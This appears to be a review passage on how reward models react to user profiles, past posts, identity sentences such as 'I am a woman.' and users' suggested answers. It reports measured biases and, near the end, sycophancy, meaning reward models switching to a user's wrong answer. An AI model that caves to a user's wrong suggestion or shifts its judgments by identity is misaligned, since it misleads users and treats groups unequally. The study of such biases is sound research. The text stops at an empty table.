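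A cleaner experiment would give one judge the relevant line alone, then add neutral lines in steps, and in a separate run add the same number of lines on related topics. If accuracy fell equally, length would be the cause, while a steeper fall with related topics would point to distraction.

All the data here is also synthetic. A single model wrote every answer, and no real person chose between them. The labels assume that people prefer an answer that shares their values, but someone who asks whether to believe in God may want to hear the case against their own view. Ghate and colleagues expect real use to be harder and treat their scores as an upper bound.

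### When a user's history lowers accuracy

The profiles in *EVALUESTEER* state the user's preferences outright, but most systems have only a record of what the user has asked before. Ma and colleagues used such records in Personalized RewardBench, published in April 2026. It has 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. A search tool retrieved each user's ten most relevant past posts to form the profile. For every question, the source data also lists about five criteria, which are the points that this user wanted an answer to cover.

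One user, bored with a PhD, asked whether to tell the supervisor. The criteria included communication with the supervisor, a comparison of possible methods and the effect on productivity. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. The first recommends an open conversation that proposes a change of method. The second suggests moving the research toward newer interests and includes little about the supervisor. Human raters scored how well both kinds of answer met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

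Without any history, the reward models did better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash was the best, at 72% to 76% depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues explain this by an overlap between personal criteria and ordinary good advice. The PhD question supports their explanation, since anyone could guess that an answer should discuss the supervisor. Raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0). A simple classifier that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time, as often as some of the reward models. Style therefore seems to be a modest shortcut, though Ma and colleagues take the classifier's result as a sign that it is no real one.

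Ma and colleagues say that general reward models lost a lot of accuracy when given the ten past posts, but they show the loss only in a chart, without giving figures in the text. In *EVALUESTEER*, by contrast, judges did better with a full profile than with none. The starting points probably explain the difference. *EVALUESTEER*'s judges began below chance and the profile stated what the user liked, so even a poor reading of it helped. Here the judges began with useful general knowledge of good answers, and old posts offer only indirect hints about the new question. In terms of the error bound, the history added more judging error than the guessing error it removed.

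It is less clear how much such accuracy matters for a trained assistant. Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models, which give each answer a number, to select a small assistant's answers or to train it. They ranked the reward models by how well the resulting assistants performed, then compared this ranking with the one by benchmark accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were weaker, at 0.14 or below. Even so, the least accurate of the six models, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best assistant by both methods.

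### Turning the history into criteria first

One remedy is to split the work. A first model reads the history and the question and writes down what this user would want from an answer, and the reward model then scores the candidates against that short list. Ma and colleagues call the first model a planner. They trained it on separate questions from the same source, with the history and the question as input and the true criteria as the text to reproduce. The reward model never sees the raw posts:

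criteria = planner(question, history)

score = R(question, criteria, answer).

With the planner's criteria, the reward models regained the performance they had lost when given the raw history, and they often scored higher than they had with no history.

In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 97.8% to 99.1% of pairs when it received the true criteria, against 72% to 76% without history or criteria. Unlike the contrast in *EVALUESTEER*, this one compares a model with itself. The input still included the user's past posts, so they did little harm once the criteria were given. For a strong judge, then, the hard part seems to be deriving the criteria, and the length of the history matters less. However, Gemini 3 Flash had written both answers from those same criteria, which made it unusually easy for it to recognise which answer met them.

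The benchmark doesn't reflect how much training data the planner needs. The planner was trained on over 24,000 questions with lists of what the asker wanted, and few developers have anything like that. If the planner misreads the history, the reward model can't correct the mistake because it sees only the planner's list. Chain of thought needs no such data and lets the judge see the profile, but it helped only two of the four judges in *EVALUESTEER*. With either method, a developer can read the criteria to see what the judge treated as relevant.

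Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on personalised data, to remove the mismatch between training without profiles and testing with them. They tried five methods on two sizes of Llama model. In the table, Bradley-Terry is the standard training formula, and the other four are published methods for fitting reward models to different users. Each entry is the percentage-point change in accuracy from adding a profile, averaged over the three topics.

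| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| GPO | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| VPL | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| PAL | −5.9 | +5.5 |
| SynthesizeMe | −2.2 | −0.3 |

The profile helped in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and topic on the 8B model, but in only 5 on the 3B model. Ma and colleagues note slight declines on the 3B model for Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe, but PAL had the largest loss, at 5.9 points. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each accuracy figure for a single topic has a margin of error of about three points. No fine-tuned model with a profile beat Gemini 3 Flash without one on any topic.

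The table also doesn't cleanly compare results with and without a profile. For Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe, the version "without" a profile still received some context about the user, so those rows measure what a summary adds to that context. In three of the five methods, the reward model receives the summary as a single list of numbers computed without reference to the question, so any line that matters for the question has already been blended with the rest.

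## The same answer scored under different user profiles

*EVALUESTEER* measured how often a judge picks the right answer for a given user. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler experiment: they kept the answer fixed, changed only the description of the user, and checked whether the score changed. It changed a lot, rising for one reward model and falling for two others. Harry and colleagues conclude that reward models treat vulnerable users arbitrarily, but the scores better support the narrower conclusion that two of the three models reacted far more to the presence of a profile than to its content.

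### One answer, seven conditions

The profiles come from Chameleon, a dataset of 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with three from each person in three different forums. For every post, GPT-4o filled in standard psychology questionnaires as if it were the writer, which gave 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. A clustering algorithm sorted the posts into six types. "Distressed-Vulnerable" scores 4.25 out of 5 for neuroticism and 2.5 out of 7 for feeling competent, while "Driven-Assertive" scores 2.88 and 4.7.

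Harry and colleagues' main finding is that 72% to 74% of the variation in these scores lies between posts by the same person rather than between people. That share includes measurement error, which may be large, because the two methods they used to extract the scores hardly agreed on any single trait (an average correlation of 0.06). The reward-model experiment does not depend on accurate scores, because the models simply read whatever profile they are given.

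GPT-4o answered 127 questions once each, without a user profile. Of these questions, 77 came from a collection of international opinion surveys and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as "Should you lend money to family members who may not pay it back?" Three reward models (ArmoRM-8B, DeBERTa-RM and Skywork-RM-8B) then scored each answer seven times, once with no profile and once with each of the six profiles, giving 889 scores per model. The profile appeared before the conversation, introduced by the words "The user has this psychological profile".

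### What the effect sizes show

Each reward model has its own scale, so a drop of 0.5 may be huge for one and trivial for another. Harry and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, which divides the change by a standard deviation:

d = (average score with the profile − average score without it) / standard deviation.

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The two common versions of d both divide the average change in score by a spread. One uses the spread of the scores, so d = −1 means the average score fell by as much as scores typically vary from question to question. The other uses the spread of the changes, so a tiny drop can produce a large d if it is nearly the same on every question. Harry and colleagues do not specify which version they used, so their figures show that the shifts are large relative to some spread but not how large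 they are in points.

The paper's main text gives d for the distressed and driven profiles, and the appendix adds the other four. The table lists the profiles from least to most neurotic, with each profile's neuroticism score followed by d for each reward model.

| Profile | Neuroticism (1–5) | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driven-Assertive | 2.88 | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |
| Supportive-Conventional | 3.25 | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
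| Risk-Seeking-Detached | 3.39 | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | 3.69 | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Self-Actualized | 4.00 | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
| Distressed-Vulnerable | 4.25 | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |

Every profile lowered Skywork's score by about the same amount, with the six changes averaging −1.07 and spanning only 0.10. The profile of an anxious, overwhelmed person had nearly the same effect as the profile of a confident person who enjoys risk. DeBERTa's changes span a wider range, 0.27, but all six are close to −1. Both patterns suggest that the models react to the presence of a profile rather than to its content.

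The full table doesn't quite support Harry and colleagues' claim that one model maximally favours the distressed user and another maximally penalises the same user. ArmoRM scored the answer slightly higher for the self-actualized profile, Skywork gave its largest penalty to both the distressed and risk-seeking profiles, and DeBERTa penalised the driven user slightly more than the distressed one. The three models disagree about the direction of the shift, but they do so for users with profiles in general, not just the distressed user.

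ArmoRM is the exception, because its shifts depend on which profile it received. They also follow neuroticism closely, rising row by row from +0.31 to +0.77 before levelling off at +0.76. ArmoRM may be scoring GPT-4o's answers as better suited to anxious people. But with 26 scales and only six profiles, some scale could easily match the shifts this closely by chance.

The paper also reports that the condition (one of six profiles or none) explains 7% to 30% of the variance in scores. This does not show that models distinguish between users, because adding any profile could shift the scores. If a reward model lowered every score by one standard deviation whenever it saw a profile, whatever the profile contained, the condition would explain about 11% of the variance.

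Harry and colleagues found a similar pattern in assistants and called it shallow persona detection. GPT-4o and two smaller models changed their answers when the prompt included a persona, but the answers hardly differed between personas. However, the prompt told the models to answer as the person described, so this tested role-play, not how assistants adapt to a user. "Shallow persona detection" describes the scores from Skywork and DeBERTa at least as well.

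### Should the score depend on the user?

Harry and colleagues judge these results against what they call the state-invariance principle. Write R(q, a, y) for the score of answer y to question q when the user has profile a. The principle requires

R(q, a, y) = R(q, b, y) for any two profiles a and b.

They defend it with an analogy to teaching. A good professor adapts to an anxious student, but whoever evaluates the professor should not mark the teaching down because the student is struggling, since that would measure the student instead. They add that training passes this fault on to the assistant, so a developer's choice of reward model may unintentionally determine how well the assistant serves distressed people.

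Taken literally, the equation compares scores under different profiles, and Skywork nearly passes that test. The large effects in the table come from comparing scores with a profile to scores without one. Harry and colleagues treat having no profile as a seventh condition.

A more serious objection is that a context-conditioned reward model is meant to judge whether an answer suits this user, and the principle rules that out. Hong and colleagues give the example of a long, detailed answer that one user finds excessive and another values for its completeness. A score that ignores the user averages the two reactions and may match neither. The teaching analogy has the same problem. An evaluator who knows that the student was panicking should give more credit for reassurance than for a brisk list of steps, but might do the reverse for a confident student.

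The principle also conflicts with Harry and colleagues' other goal, that assistants should adapt to a user's psychology. If each answer gets the same score for every user, the highest-scoring answer is also the same for every user, and training on those scores doesn't teach the assistant to adapt. They built the 50 dilemmas so that the appropriate answer "genuinely depends on user psychology", in which case the score should too. Near the end of the paper, they ask for something more reasonable, reward models that respond to psychological context "in principled, consistent ways".

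An answer's score should not change with the user's profile when the profile is irrelevant to the question. For example, a user's neuroticism should not affect the score of a balanced answer about the gap between rich and poor. Profiles explained less of the variance in scores on the opinion questions (3% for ArmoRM, 23% for DeBERTa and 6% for Skywork) than on the dilemmas (22%, 60% and 38%). The models may have reacted more to profiles where psychology mattered, or scores on the dilemmas may have varied less to begin with, so that a drop in score of the same size explained more of the variance.

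Even Skywork's uniform penalty may be reasonable, because GPT-4o wrote its answers without a profile and so didn't tailor them to any of the six users. A reward model that favors tailored answers would lower a generic answer's score whenever it was given a user profile, and by a similar amount each time. The profile card even ended with guidance on emotional expression, communication and decisions, which GPT-4o hadn't seen. But a reward model that lowers scores whenever the context contains unfamiliar text would produce the same results, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

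### Why one answer per question cannot show a changed ranking

Reward models affect training mainly through comparisons between answers, but this experiment scores only one answer to each question. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves the predicted preference unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such a shift also leaves unchanged the predicted rankings of any number of answers and the best policy an assistant can learn, even if the amount varies with the prompt, which here includes the profile.

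A reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt never learns to make scores comparable between prompts, and adding a user profile changes the prompt. When the profile describes a vulnerable user, ArmoRM may add a constant to every answer's score and Skywork may subtract one, while both rank every set of answers identically. Harry and colleagues write that one model predicts that vulnerable users will like the answer and the other predicts that they will dislike it, so "they cannot both be right". But this difference in scores doesn't imply that an assistant trained with ArmoRM would learn to "prioritize" distressed users and one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

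The hypothetical scores below show how much the design can miss. Models F and N both score a generic, a gentle and a direct answer to the question about lending money. Model F scores each answer by how well it fits the user's profile, while model N lowers every score by 1.1 when a profile is included.

| Answer | No profile | F, distressed | F, driven | N, distressed | N, driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
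| Generic | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gentle | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Direct | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Harry and colleagues' experiment measures only the top row, where the two models are identical. Model F picks the gentle answer for the distressed user and the direct one for the driven user, while model N picks the generic answer for everyone. The models differ in how the margin between the gentle and direct answers changes with the profile. For model F, the margin is +0.8 with the distressed profile and −0.8 with the driven one, a difference of 1.6. For model N, the difference is zero. This calculation cancels out any constant penalty for having a profile and any general preference for one of the answers.

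The shift can still do harm when a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score, since Skywork would discard more answers to users with profiles and ArmoRM would discard fewer. The shifts may also change rankings. Ma and colleagues found that pasting users' histories into general reward models made them less accurate at choosing between two answers, so some of the choices must have changed. But that was a different test with different profiles, and it doesn't show whether rankings changed in the Chameleon experiment.

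### Giving the judge a scrambled profile

UXBench Pro compares pairs of answers and includes a control that the Chameleon experiment lacks. Hong and colleagues had seven assistants answer 1,000 requests based on real conversations, once with the user's profile in the prompt and once without it. The reward model then chose between the two answers, either with or without access to the profile.

The reward model preferred the profile-free answer in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no profile and in 54.8% when it had the user's true profile, a drop of 7.7 points. With a scrambled profile, it preferred that answer about 59.2% of the time. The match between profile and user therefore explains 4.4 points, or 57% of the drop. The other 3.3 points are too much to ignore, and a test without the scrambled condition would attribute them to personalisation as well.

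Matching the profile to the user accounts for 66% of the effect for "expressive" users, who often give both likes and dislikes, but only 34% for "silent" users, who react to fewer than 1% of their prompts or never react. For silent users, about two-thirds of the effect therefore persists with the wrong profile. Silent users and those who react only occasionally make up 65.6% of the test. Their profiles probably contain little about their tastes, so matching the profile to the user makes less difference.

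Hong and colleagues don't describe how they scrambled the profiles, which makes the remainder hard to interpret. Facets drawn at random, for instance, could form a profile that fits no real person. Their placebo test measured accuracy, which can stay the same if as many verdicts flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The test therefore doesn't rule out that any description of a person shifts the reward model's verdicts.

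A reward model can be sensitive to a profile's content without reading it correctly. In the test against users' real choices, reversing all seven facets shifted accuracy by 17.4 points on the pairs decided by style, and changing only the user's expertise shifted it by 11.0. But in a stricter test of whether the reward model favoured answers that suited the user's technical proficiency, Hong and colleagues found no significant effect (−2.3 points over 258 pairs, p = 0.34).

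The scrambled profile separates two causes of a shift, but it can't show whether the shift is an improvement. No user chose between the answers written with and without a profile, so it is unclear whether 62.5% or 54.8% is closer to what people wanted.

### What a stranger's profile can and cannot isolate

A scrambled profile also changes more than the user's identity. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* with a language model that sorted news articles into 15 categories, using six past articles from a user's history. Their task does not involve a reward model, but the control has the same problem.

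The model was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history and 69.2% of the time with a random user's history. A model trained without any history reached 77.1%, so the user's own history added only 2.3 points, and most of the 10.1-point gap came from the harm done by the wrong history rather than from personalisation. Romanova and colleagues still reproduced 86% of the gap after replacing the articles with only their category labels, so the random history had mostly supplied the wrong topics. For users the model had not seen in training, swapping in a similar user's history lowered accuracy by only 0.65 points, with an interval that includes zero.

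In UXBench Pro, the scrambled profile scored between no profile and the true one (59.2% against 62.5% and 54.8%), so it did not mislead the reward model overall. Some of the 4.4-point difference may still come from broad facts that many users share, such as age group. That matters only if the developer claims that the model has learned about the individual, since age group is also relevant context. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which studies assistants with user histories, uses similar graded controls, replacing a user's records with closely matched or random ones from other people. It cautions that even these comparisons do not identify a causal effect of the user's identity.

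A full test would therefore show the reward model a series of profiles, each of which adds one thing to the one above it.

| Profile in the reward model's input | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Meaningless text of the same length and format | Extra text in an unfamiliar place |
| A random person's profile | Real facts about somebody |
| A similar person's profile | The right topics and background |
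| The user's own profile | Facts specific to this user |

Every test should include a random person's profile. The difference between no profile and the true profile always combines the effect of adding any description with the effect of adding the right one, and more data from those two conditions cannot separate them. The random profile matters most when the test is about a sensitive group, because without it a reaction to any profile will look like a reaction to that group.

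No real person asked the Chameleon questions, so none of the six profiles was the asker's own. Comparing the profiles with one another is the experiment's closest equivalent to a scrambled control. For Skywork and DeBERTa, this comparison shows that most of the shift in score is common to all six.

A better version of the experiment would add two answers per question, one written for the distressed user and one for the driven user, and a meaningless profile as an eighth condition. It would still take little compute, with 127 × 3 × 8 = 3,048 scores per model instead of 889. If Skywork's scores fell because the profile text was unfamiliar, the meaningless profile should lower them about as much as the real ones did. If they fell because the answers ignored the user, the meaningless profile should have little effect, and each tailored answer should recover some of the lost score under the profile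 it was written for.

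## A one-sentence identity statement and its effect on rankings

The Chameleon experiment scored one answer at a time, so it could not show whether a profile changes which answer wins. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." at the start of an answer and checked whether the reward model's choice between answers changed. They call such a shift prefix bias. For a model trained on legal advice, adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer cut accuracy from 79% to 61%.

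### Auto-influence and cross-influence

Their reward models take the request and both answers together as input, and score them with the answers in both orders to cancel any effect of position. M(q, a, b) is 1 if the model picks answer a over answer b for request q, and 0 otherwise.

Auto-influence compares an answer with itself. One copy gets prefix p₁, the other gets p₂, and the win rate is

w(p₁, p₂) = average of M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a) over all requests and answers.

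The two copies are otherwise identical, so an unbiased model should pick each one half the time. The win-rate deviation, w − 0.5, ranges from −0.5 to +0.5, and auto-influence is the absolute value of this deviation.

Cross-influence uses two different answers, one of which people preferred. The better answer gets p₁ and the worse one p₂:

acc(p₁, p₂) = average of M(q, p₁ + better, p₂ + worse).

The accuracy deviation is acc(p₁, p₂) minus the accuracy with no prefixes, and cross-influence is its size.

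Auto-influence measures how consistently a prefix helps an answer, while cross-influence measures whether it helps enough to change rankings, so the two can differ a lot. Suppose a prefix adds 0.3 to the score of any answer that carries it. If two answers are identical, the copy with the prefix always wins, and the win-rate deviation is +0.5, the maximum. But if one answer leads another by 0.8, adding the prefix to the lower-scoring answer cannot reverse the choice.

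### The legal-advice results

The case study uses the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which pairs comments on the same Reddit post and treats the comment with more upvotes as the better one. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data from the legal-advice forum. Without prefixes, it agreed with the upvotes on 79.05% of pairs.

A comment prefixed with "I am a man." beat the same comment prefixed with "I am a woman." 9.5% of the time (a win-rate deviation of −0.4046 from 0.5). Against the comment with no prefix, the "I am a woman." version won 98.8% of the time and the "I am a man." version won 93.0%.

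The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each combination added or removed.

| Prefix on the better answer | None on the worse | "I am a man." on the worse | "I am a woman." on the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3.66 | −17.96 |
| "I am a man." | +1.62 | −0.37 | −9.16 |
| "I am a woman." | +8.95 | +5.81 | −0.10 |

Accuracy is 88.0% when only the better answer begins with "I am a woman." and 61.1% when only the worse answer does. Compared with using no prefix, the loss in the second case is larger than the gain in the first, partly because the model already made more correct choices than wrong ones. If the sentence always helps the answer that carries it, as the 98.8% win rate suggests, it reversed about 23% of the correct choices when added to the worse answer and 43% of the wrong ones when added to the better answer. The wrong choices were probably closer calls.

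Race prefixes had similar effects. The version with "I am black." beat the one with no prefix 99.4% of the time and the one with "I am white." 79.4% of the time. Adding "I am black." to only the worse answer caused a 15.18-point drop.

These results also show that a prefix's win rate is a poor guide to its effect on rankings. "I am black." beat "I am hispanic." on 82% of identical answers, but accuracy changed by less than 2 points whichever of the two was attached to the better answer. "I am hispanic." beat "I am white." only 73% of the time, yet putting the Hispanic prefix on the worse answer and the white one on the better answer lowered accuracy by 9.21 points. The black prefix's advantage over the Hispanic one must have been consistent but small.

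### Differences between models and datasets

Kumar and colleagues repeated the legal-advice test with seven pretrained models. The table gives each reward model's accuracy without prefixes, the average size of its win-rate deviation (at most 0.5), and the average size of its accuracy deviation in percentage points.

| Pretrained model | Accuracy | Gender, win rate | Gender, accuracy | Race, win rate | Race, accuracy |
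|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 70.6% | 0.439 | 4.2 | 0.322 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 79.5% | 0.479 | 11.0 | 0.484 | 12.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.5% | 0.417 | 13.9 | 0.380 | 12.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 79.4% | 0.364 | 6.2 | 0.333 | 6.9 |
| Llama 7B | 79.1% | 0.454 | 9.6 | 0.409 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 0.441 | 5.3 | 0.366 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.9% | 0.374 | 5.8 | 0.335 | 7.7 |

Every model had a large win-rate deviation, but the accuracy deviations varied about fivefold. The average accuracy deviations are somewhat low because they include cases where both answers carry the same prefix. Without those cases, Llama 2 7B's average for gender rises from 5.3 to 7.9 points.

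Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the bias better, citing Llama 2 13B. The table supports this only weakly, since the 13B model had lower win-rate deviations than Llama 2 7B but slightly higher accuracy deviations. Across all datasets, they report the opposite pattern for the 13B model, with more auto-influence and less cross-influence.

The direction of the bias depended on the data. In all four SHP forums tested (legal advice, simple explanations, human resources and academia), the trained models favoured "I am a woman." over both "I am a man." and no prefix. For race, the usual order of preference was black, Hispanic, white, then no prefix. The effect was smaller on average in the human-resources forum, but still severe for some combinations of prefixes. Llama 2 7B's accuracy there fell to 47.08%, below chance, when the better answer had the prefix "I am a man." and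 the worse one had "I am a woman."

On HH-RLHF, where a language model wrote the answers, reward models favoured answers with no prefix. Prefixes still changed accuracy by about 10% on average, though the effect was much weaker on the harmlessness portion. Kumar and colleagues say the models favoured answers with no prefix because a claim to be human looks unnatural in a machine-written answer. That seems reasonable, and it means a penalty for an identity statement isn't necessarily prejudice against the group it names.

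### Where the bias comes from

The bias could come from the pretrained model or from the preference data. To separate these two sources, Kumar and colleagues tested the pretrained models before any reward training. They asked each model which of two answers was better and compared the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2".

The pretrained models had different preferences. For instance, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon 7B did the reverse. After training on SHP, the models converged on the same preferences for "woman" and "black". Kumar and colleagues conclude that the preference data introduces most of the bias.

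The convergence is good evidence for that conclusion, and the different direction on HH-RLHF is further evidence. However, we don't know from this evidence what in the data produces the preference. Reddit users may upvote comments whose writers say who they are, which would explain why any identity statement beat none, but not why "woman" beat "man". Nobody has checked whether such statements predict upvotes in these forums.

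### Training with random prefixes

Kumar and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama 2 7B by augmenting its training data:

1. Take a request with its better and worse answers.
2. Draw a random pair of prefixes from the set, such as "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", and attach one to each answer.
3. Keep the original label, on the assumption that the prefix doesn't change which answer people prefer.
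4. Make three such copies of every example, add them to the data and train with the usual loss.

Random assignment makes the prefix useless for predicting the label. Suppose the better answer scores 0.8 higher without the prefix, and the model gives a bonus of 1.0 to an answer that starts with "I am a woman." When the prefix is on the better answer, the margin is 1.8 and the loss is 0.15. When it is on the worse answer, the margin is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80. The average loss, 0.48, is higher than the 0.37 the model would get by ignoring the prefix, so training shrinks the bonus.

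The augmented model's accuracy deviations were substantially lower than the ordinary reward model's, and its win-rate deviations between identity statements were close to zero. The two models had comparable accuracy on unmodified data. Kumar and colleagues present these comparisons only in charts, so the size of the improvement and of any loss in accuracy is hard to state precisely. Augmentation also makes the training set at least three times as large.

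The improvement partly carried over to new prefixes. A model trained with race prefixes had smaller accuracy deviations on gender prefixes than the ordinary model, but larger deviations than a model trained with gender prefixes.

The augmented models were still biased, clearly favouring answers without the prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a better ability to distinguish necessary from extraneous information. But a model that ignored the prefix would pick each copy of an answer half the time, so the augmented models still react to the prefix, now by penalising it. The penalty is probably small, since accuracy changed little.

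The assumption in step 3 also fails for some requests. A reader asking what it is like to be a woman in a mostly male department might reasonably trust a comment more if a woman wrote it, but the augmentation still teaches the model to disregard the identity statement. Other methods alter the context instead of the answer, but they require the same decision about labels.

### An answer's author and the person asking

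Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes don't reflect how users usually write or how developers collect preference data. They use the prefixes as a controlled test and argue that similar information can reach a reward model through earlier messages, system prompts or user profiles. But the prefix is part of the answer, so "I am a woman." describes the commenter, not the person asking for legal advice.

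The position of the sentence also matters for training. Reinforcement learning could teach an assistant to open its answers with "I am a woman." if that raised its score. The assistant cannot change the user's message, which is the same for every candidate answer.

Another limit is that the models date from 2023 or earlier, have at most 13 billion parameters, and were all fine-tuned by Kumar and colleagues for one pass over the data. An author's gender had much less effect on more recent LLM judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, pairs of answers, one labelled as written by a man and the other by a woman. Swapping the labels changed how often a judge picked the first answer by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Switching between "I am a woman." and "I am a man." changed the legal-advice model's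 accuracy by 15 points.

With only 100 pairs per test, the judges' small shifts could be chance. The judges did respond to other labels. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" shifted one judge's choices by 74 points on creative writing. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that gender bias also persists in newer dedicated reward models, but they tested gendered wording and stereotypes rather than identity statements.

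### Identity in the request

When Kumar and colleagues attached the same sentence to both answers, the legal-advice model's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. This condition is the closest in their experiment to a statement shared by every answer, though accuracy can stay steady even if some of the model's choices flip.

*Reward Model Perspectives* tested steering prompts that put descriptions such as "I was born as a female." in the request before survey questions. The effects were small, between 0.064 and 0.148 depending on how the prompt introduced the identity, and the prompts did not fix the models' poor fit with demographic groups. The small effects aren't evidence of robustness, because the identity was relevant there and the models mostly failed to use it as they were supposed to.

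Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) test irrelevant identity more directly in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built pairs of requests that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male. They used the 1,737 pairs for which the answer should not depend on the difference under their labelling policy, which was developed with domain experts. The person described is sometimes someone other than the user, such as a patient.

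A small assistant model wrote 16 answers to each request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, scored each answer under both versions of the request. Demir and colleagues kept only answers with no race or gender words to swap, so the scored text was identical under both versions.

The white version of the request produced the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons, and the male version did so in 73.8%. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases. The legal-advice model's scores differed in the opposite direction, but that result concerns the identity of the answer's author, while this one concerns the person in the request.

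A uniform shift would leave rankings unchanged, but this one also depended on which version of the request the answer was written for.

| Answer written for | Average gain from the white or male version |
|---|---|
| White version | +0.331 |
| Black version | +0.153 |
| Male version | +0.379 |
| Female version | +0.088 |

Changing the request from female to male therefore raises the average margin of answers written for the male version over those written for the female version by 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.29. For race, the change is 0.18. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin change of 0.29 would turn an even choice into a 57% preference. These averages don't show how many pairs change winner.

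Demir and colleagues conclude that the reward model favours content tailored to the person described, even when that person's race or gender should not matter. They then trained the assistant with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same request. This comparison cancels the constant 0.24 but keeps the reward for tailoring. After training, the reward model scored the assistant's answers as more helpful, but LLM judges rated them lower on all four measures of equal treatment, including whether advice and tone would stay the same for the other group.

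## How often a user's suggested answer changes the reward model's choice

Demir and colleagues found that an irrelevant fact about a person moved a reward model's average margin by two or three tenths of a point. A user's suggested answer often changes which response the model prefers. *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), a study of flaws that persist in strong reward models, measured how often this happens. The researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could mark each change as right or wrong.

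### The prompts, the questions and the models

The test adds the sentence "I think the answer is [option]" to the user's question. Each candidate response reads "The answer is [option]." The reward model scores every response, and the highest-scoring one is its choice. Scoring the same responses without the added sentence shows which one the model chooses when the user suggests no answer.

The questions come from four sets:

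- GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of a collection of school maths problems (7,468 questions)
- MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects (13,542)
- PlausibleQA, factual questions whose three wrong options are the most plausible ones available (738)
- BigBench, here 18 varied multiple-choice tasks (5,567)

Of the five reward models, DeBERTa dates from 2023 and the other four are newer. The newer models are named here by developer, base model and size in billions of parameters: Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, Skywork-Qwen-8B, Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B. Demir and colleagues also tested Skywork-Qwen-8B.

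### One question, before and after the suggestion

The correct answer to "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. How much do 12 pens cost?" is £8, but a hasty reader might multiply 12 by 2 and get £24. The scores below are invented. When the user doesn't suggest an answer, model X gets the question right and model Y gets it wrong.

| Response | X, question alone | X, user suggests £24 | Y, question alone | Y, user suggests £8 |
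|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| £24 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| £6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| £4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The user's sentence changes X's margin between £8 and £24 from +0.9 to −0.7, so X switches to the wrong answer. Y's margin goes from −0.5 to +1.1, so Y switches to the right one. Both models add 1.6 to the response that agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right.

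The test misses any bonus for the user's suggested answer that is too small to change the reward model's choice. Such a bonus can still do harm, because *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

### Cave rate and help rate

The cave rate is the share of a reward model's initially correct answers that become wrong after the user suggests a wrong answer. The help rate is the share of its initially wrong answers that become correct after the user suggests the correct answer. Papers on assistants, such as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), call the first kind of switch regressive sycophancy and the second progressive sycophancy.

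A model that ignores the user has a cave rate of 0% and a help rate of 0%. A model that always adopts the user's answer scores 100% on both. Reporting the cave rate alone would make the first model look perfect, though it also throws away every correct hint. How much that loss matters depends on how often users are right. If the model alone is right on a share A of questions, following suggestions as it does raises its accuracy only when users are right more often than

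A × cave / (A × cave + (1 − A) × help).

This assumes that a correct suggestion never changes a correct verdict. If the model always adopts the suggestion, the threshold is A, so users have to be more accurate than the model.

The table gives the cave rate and then the help rate, in per cent.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
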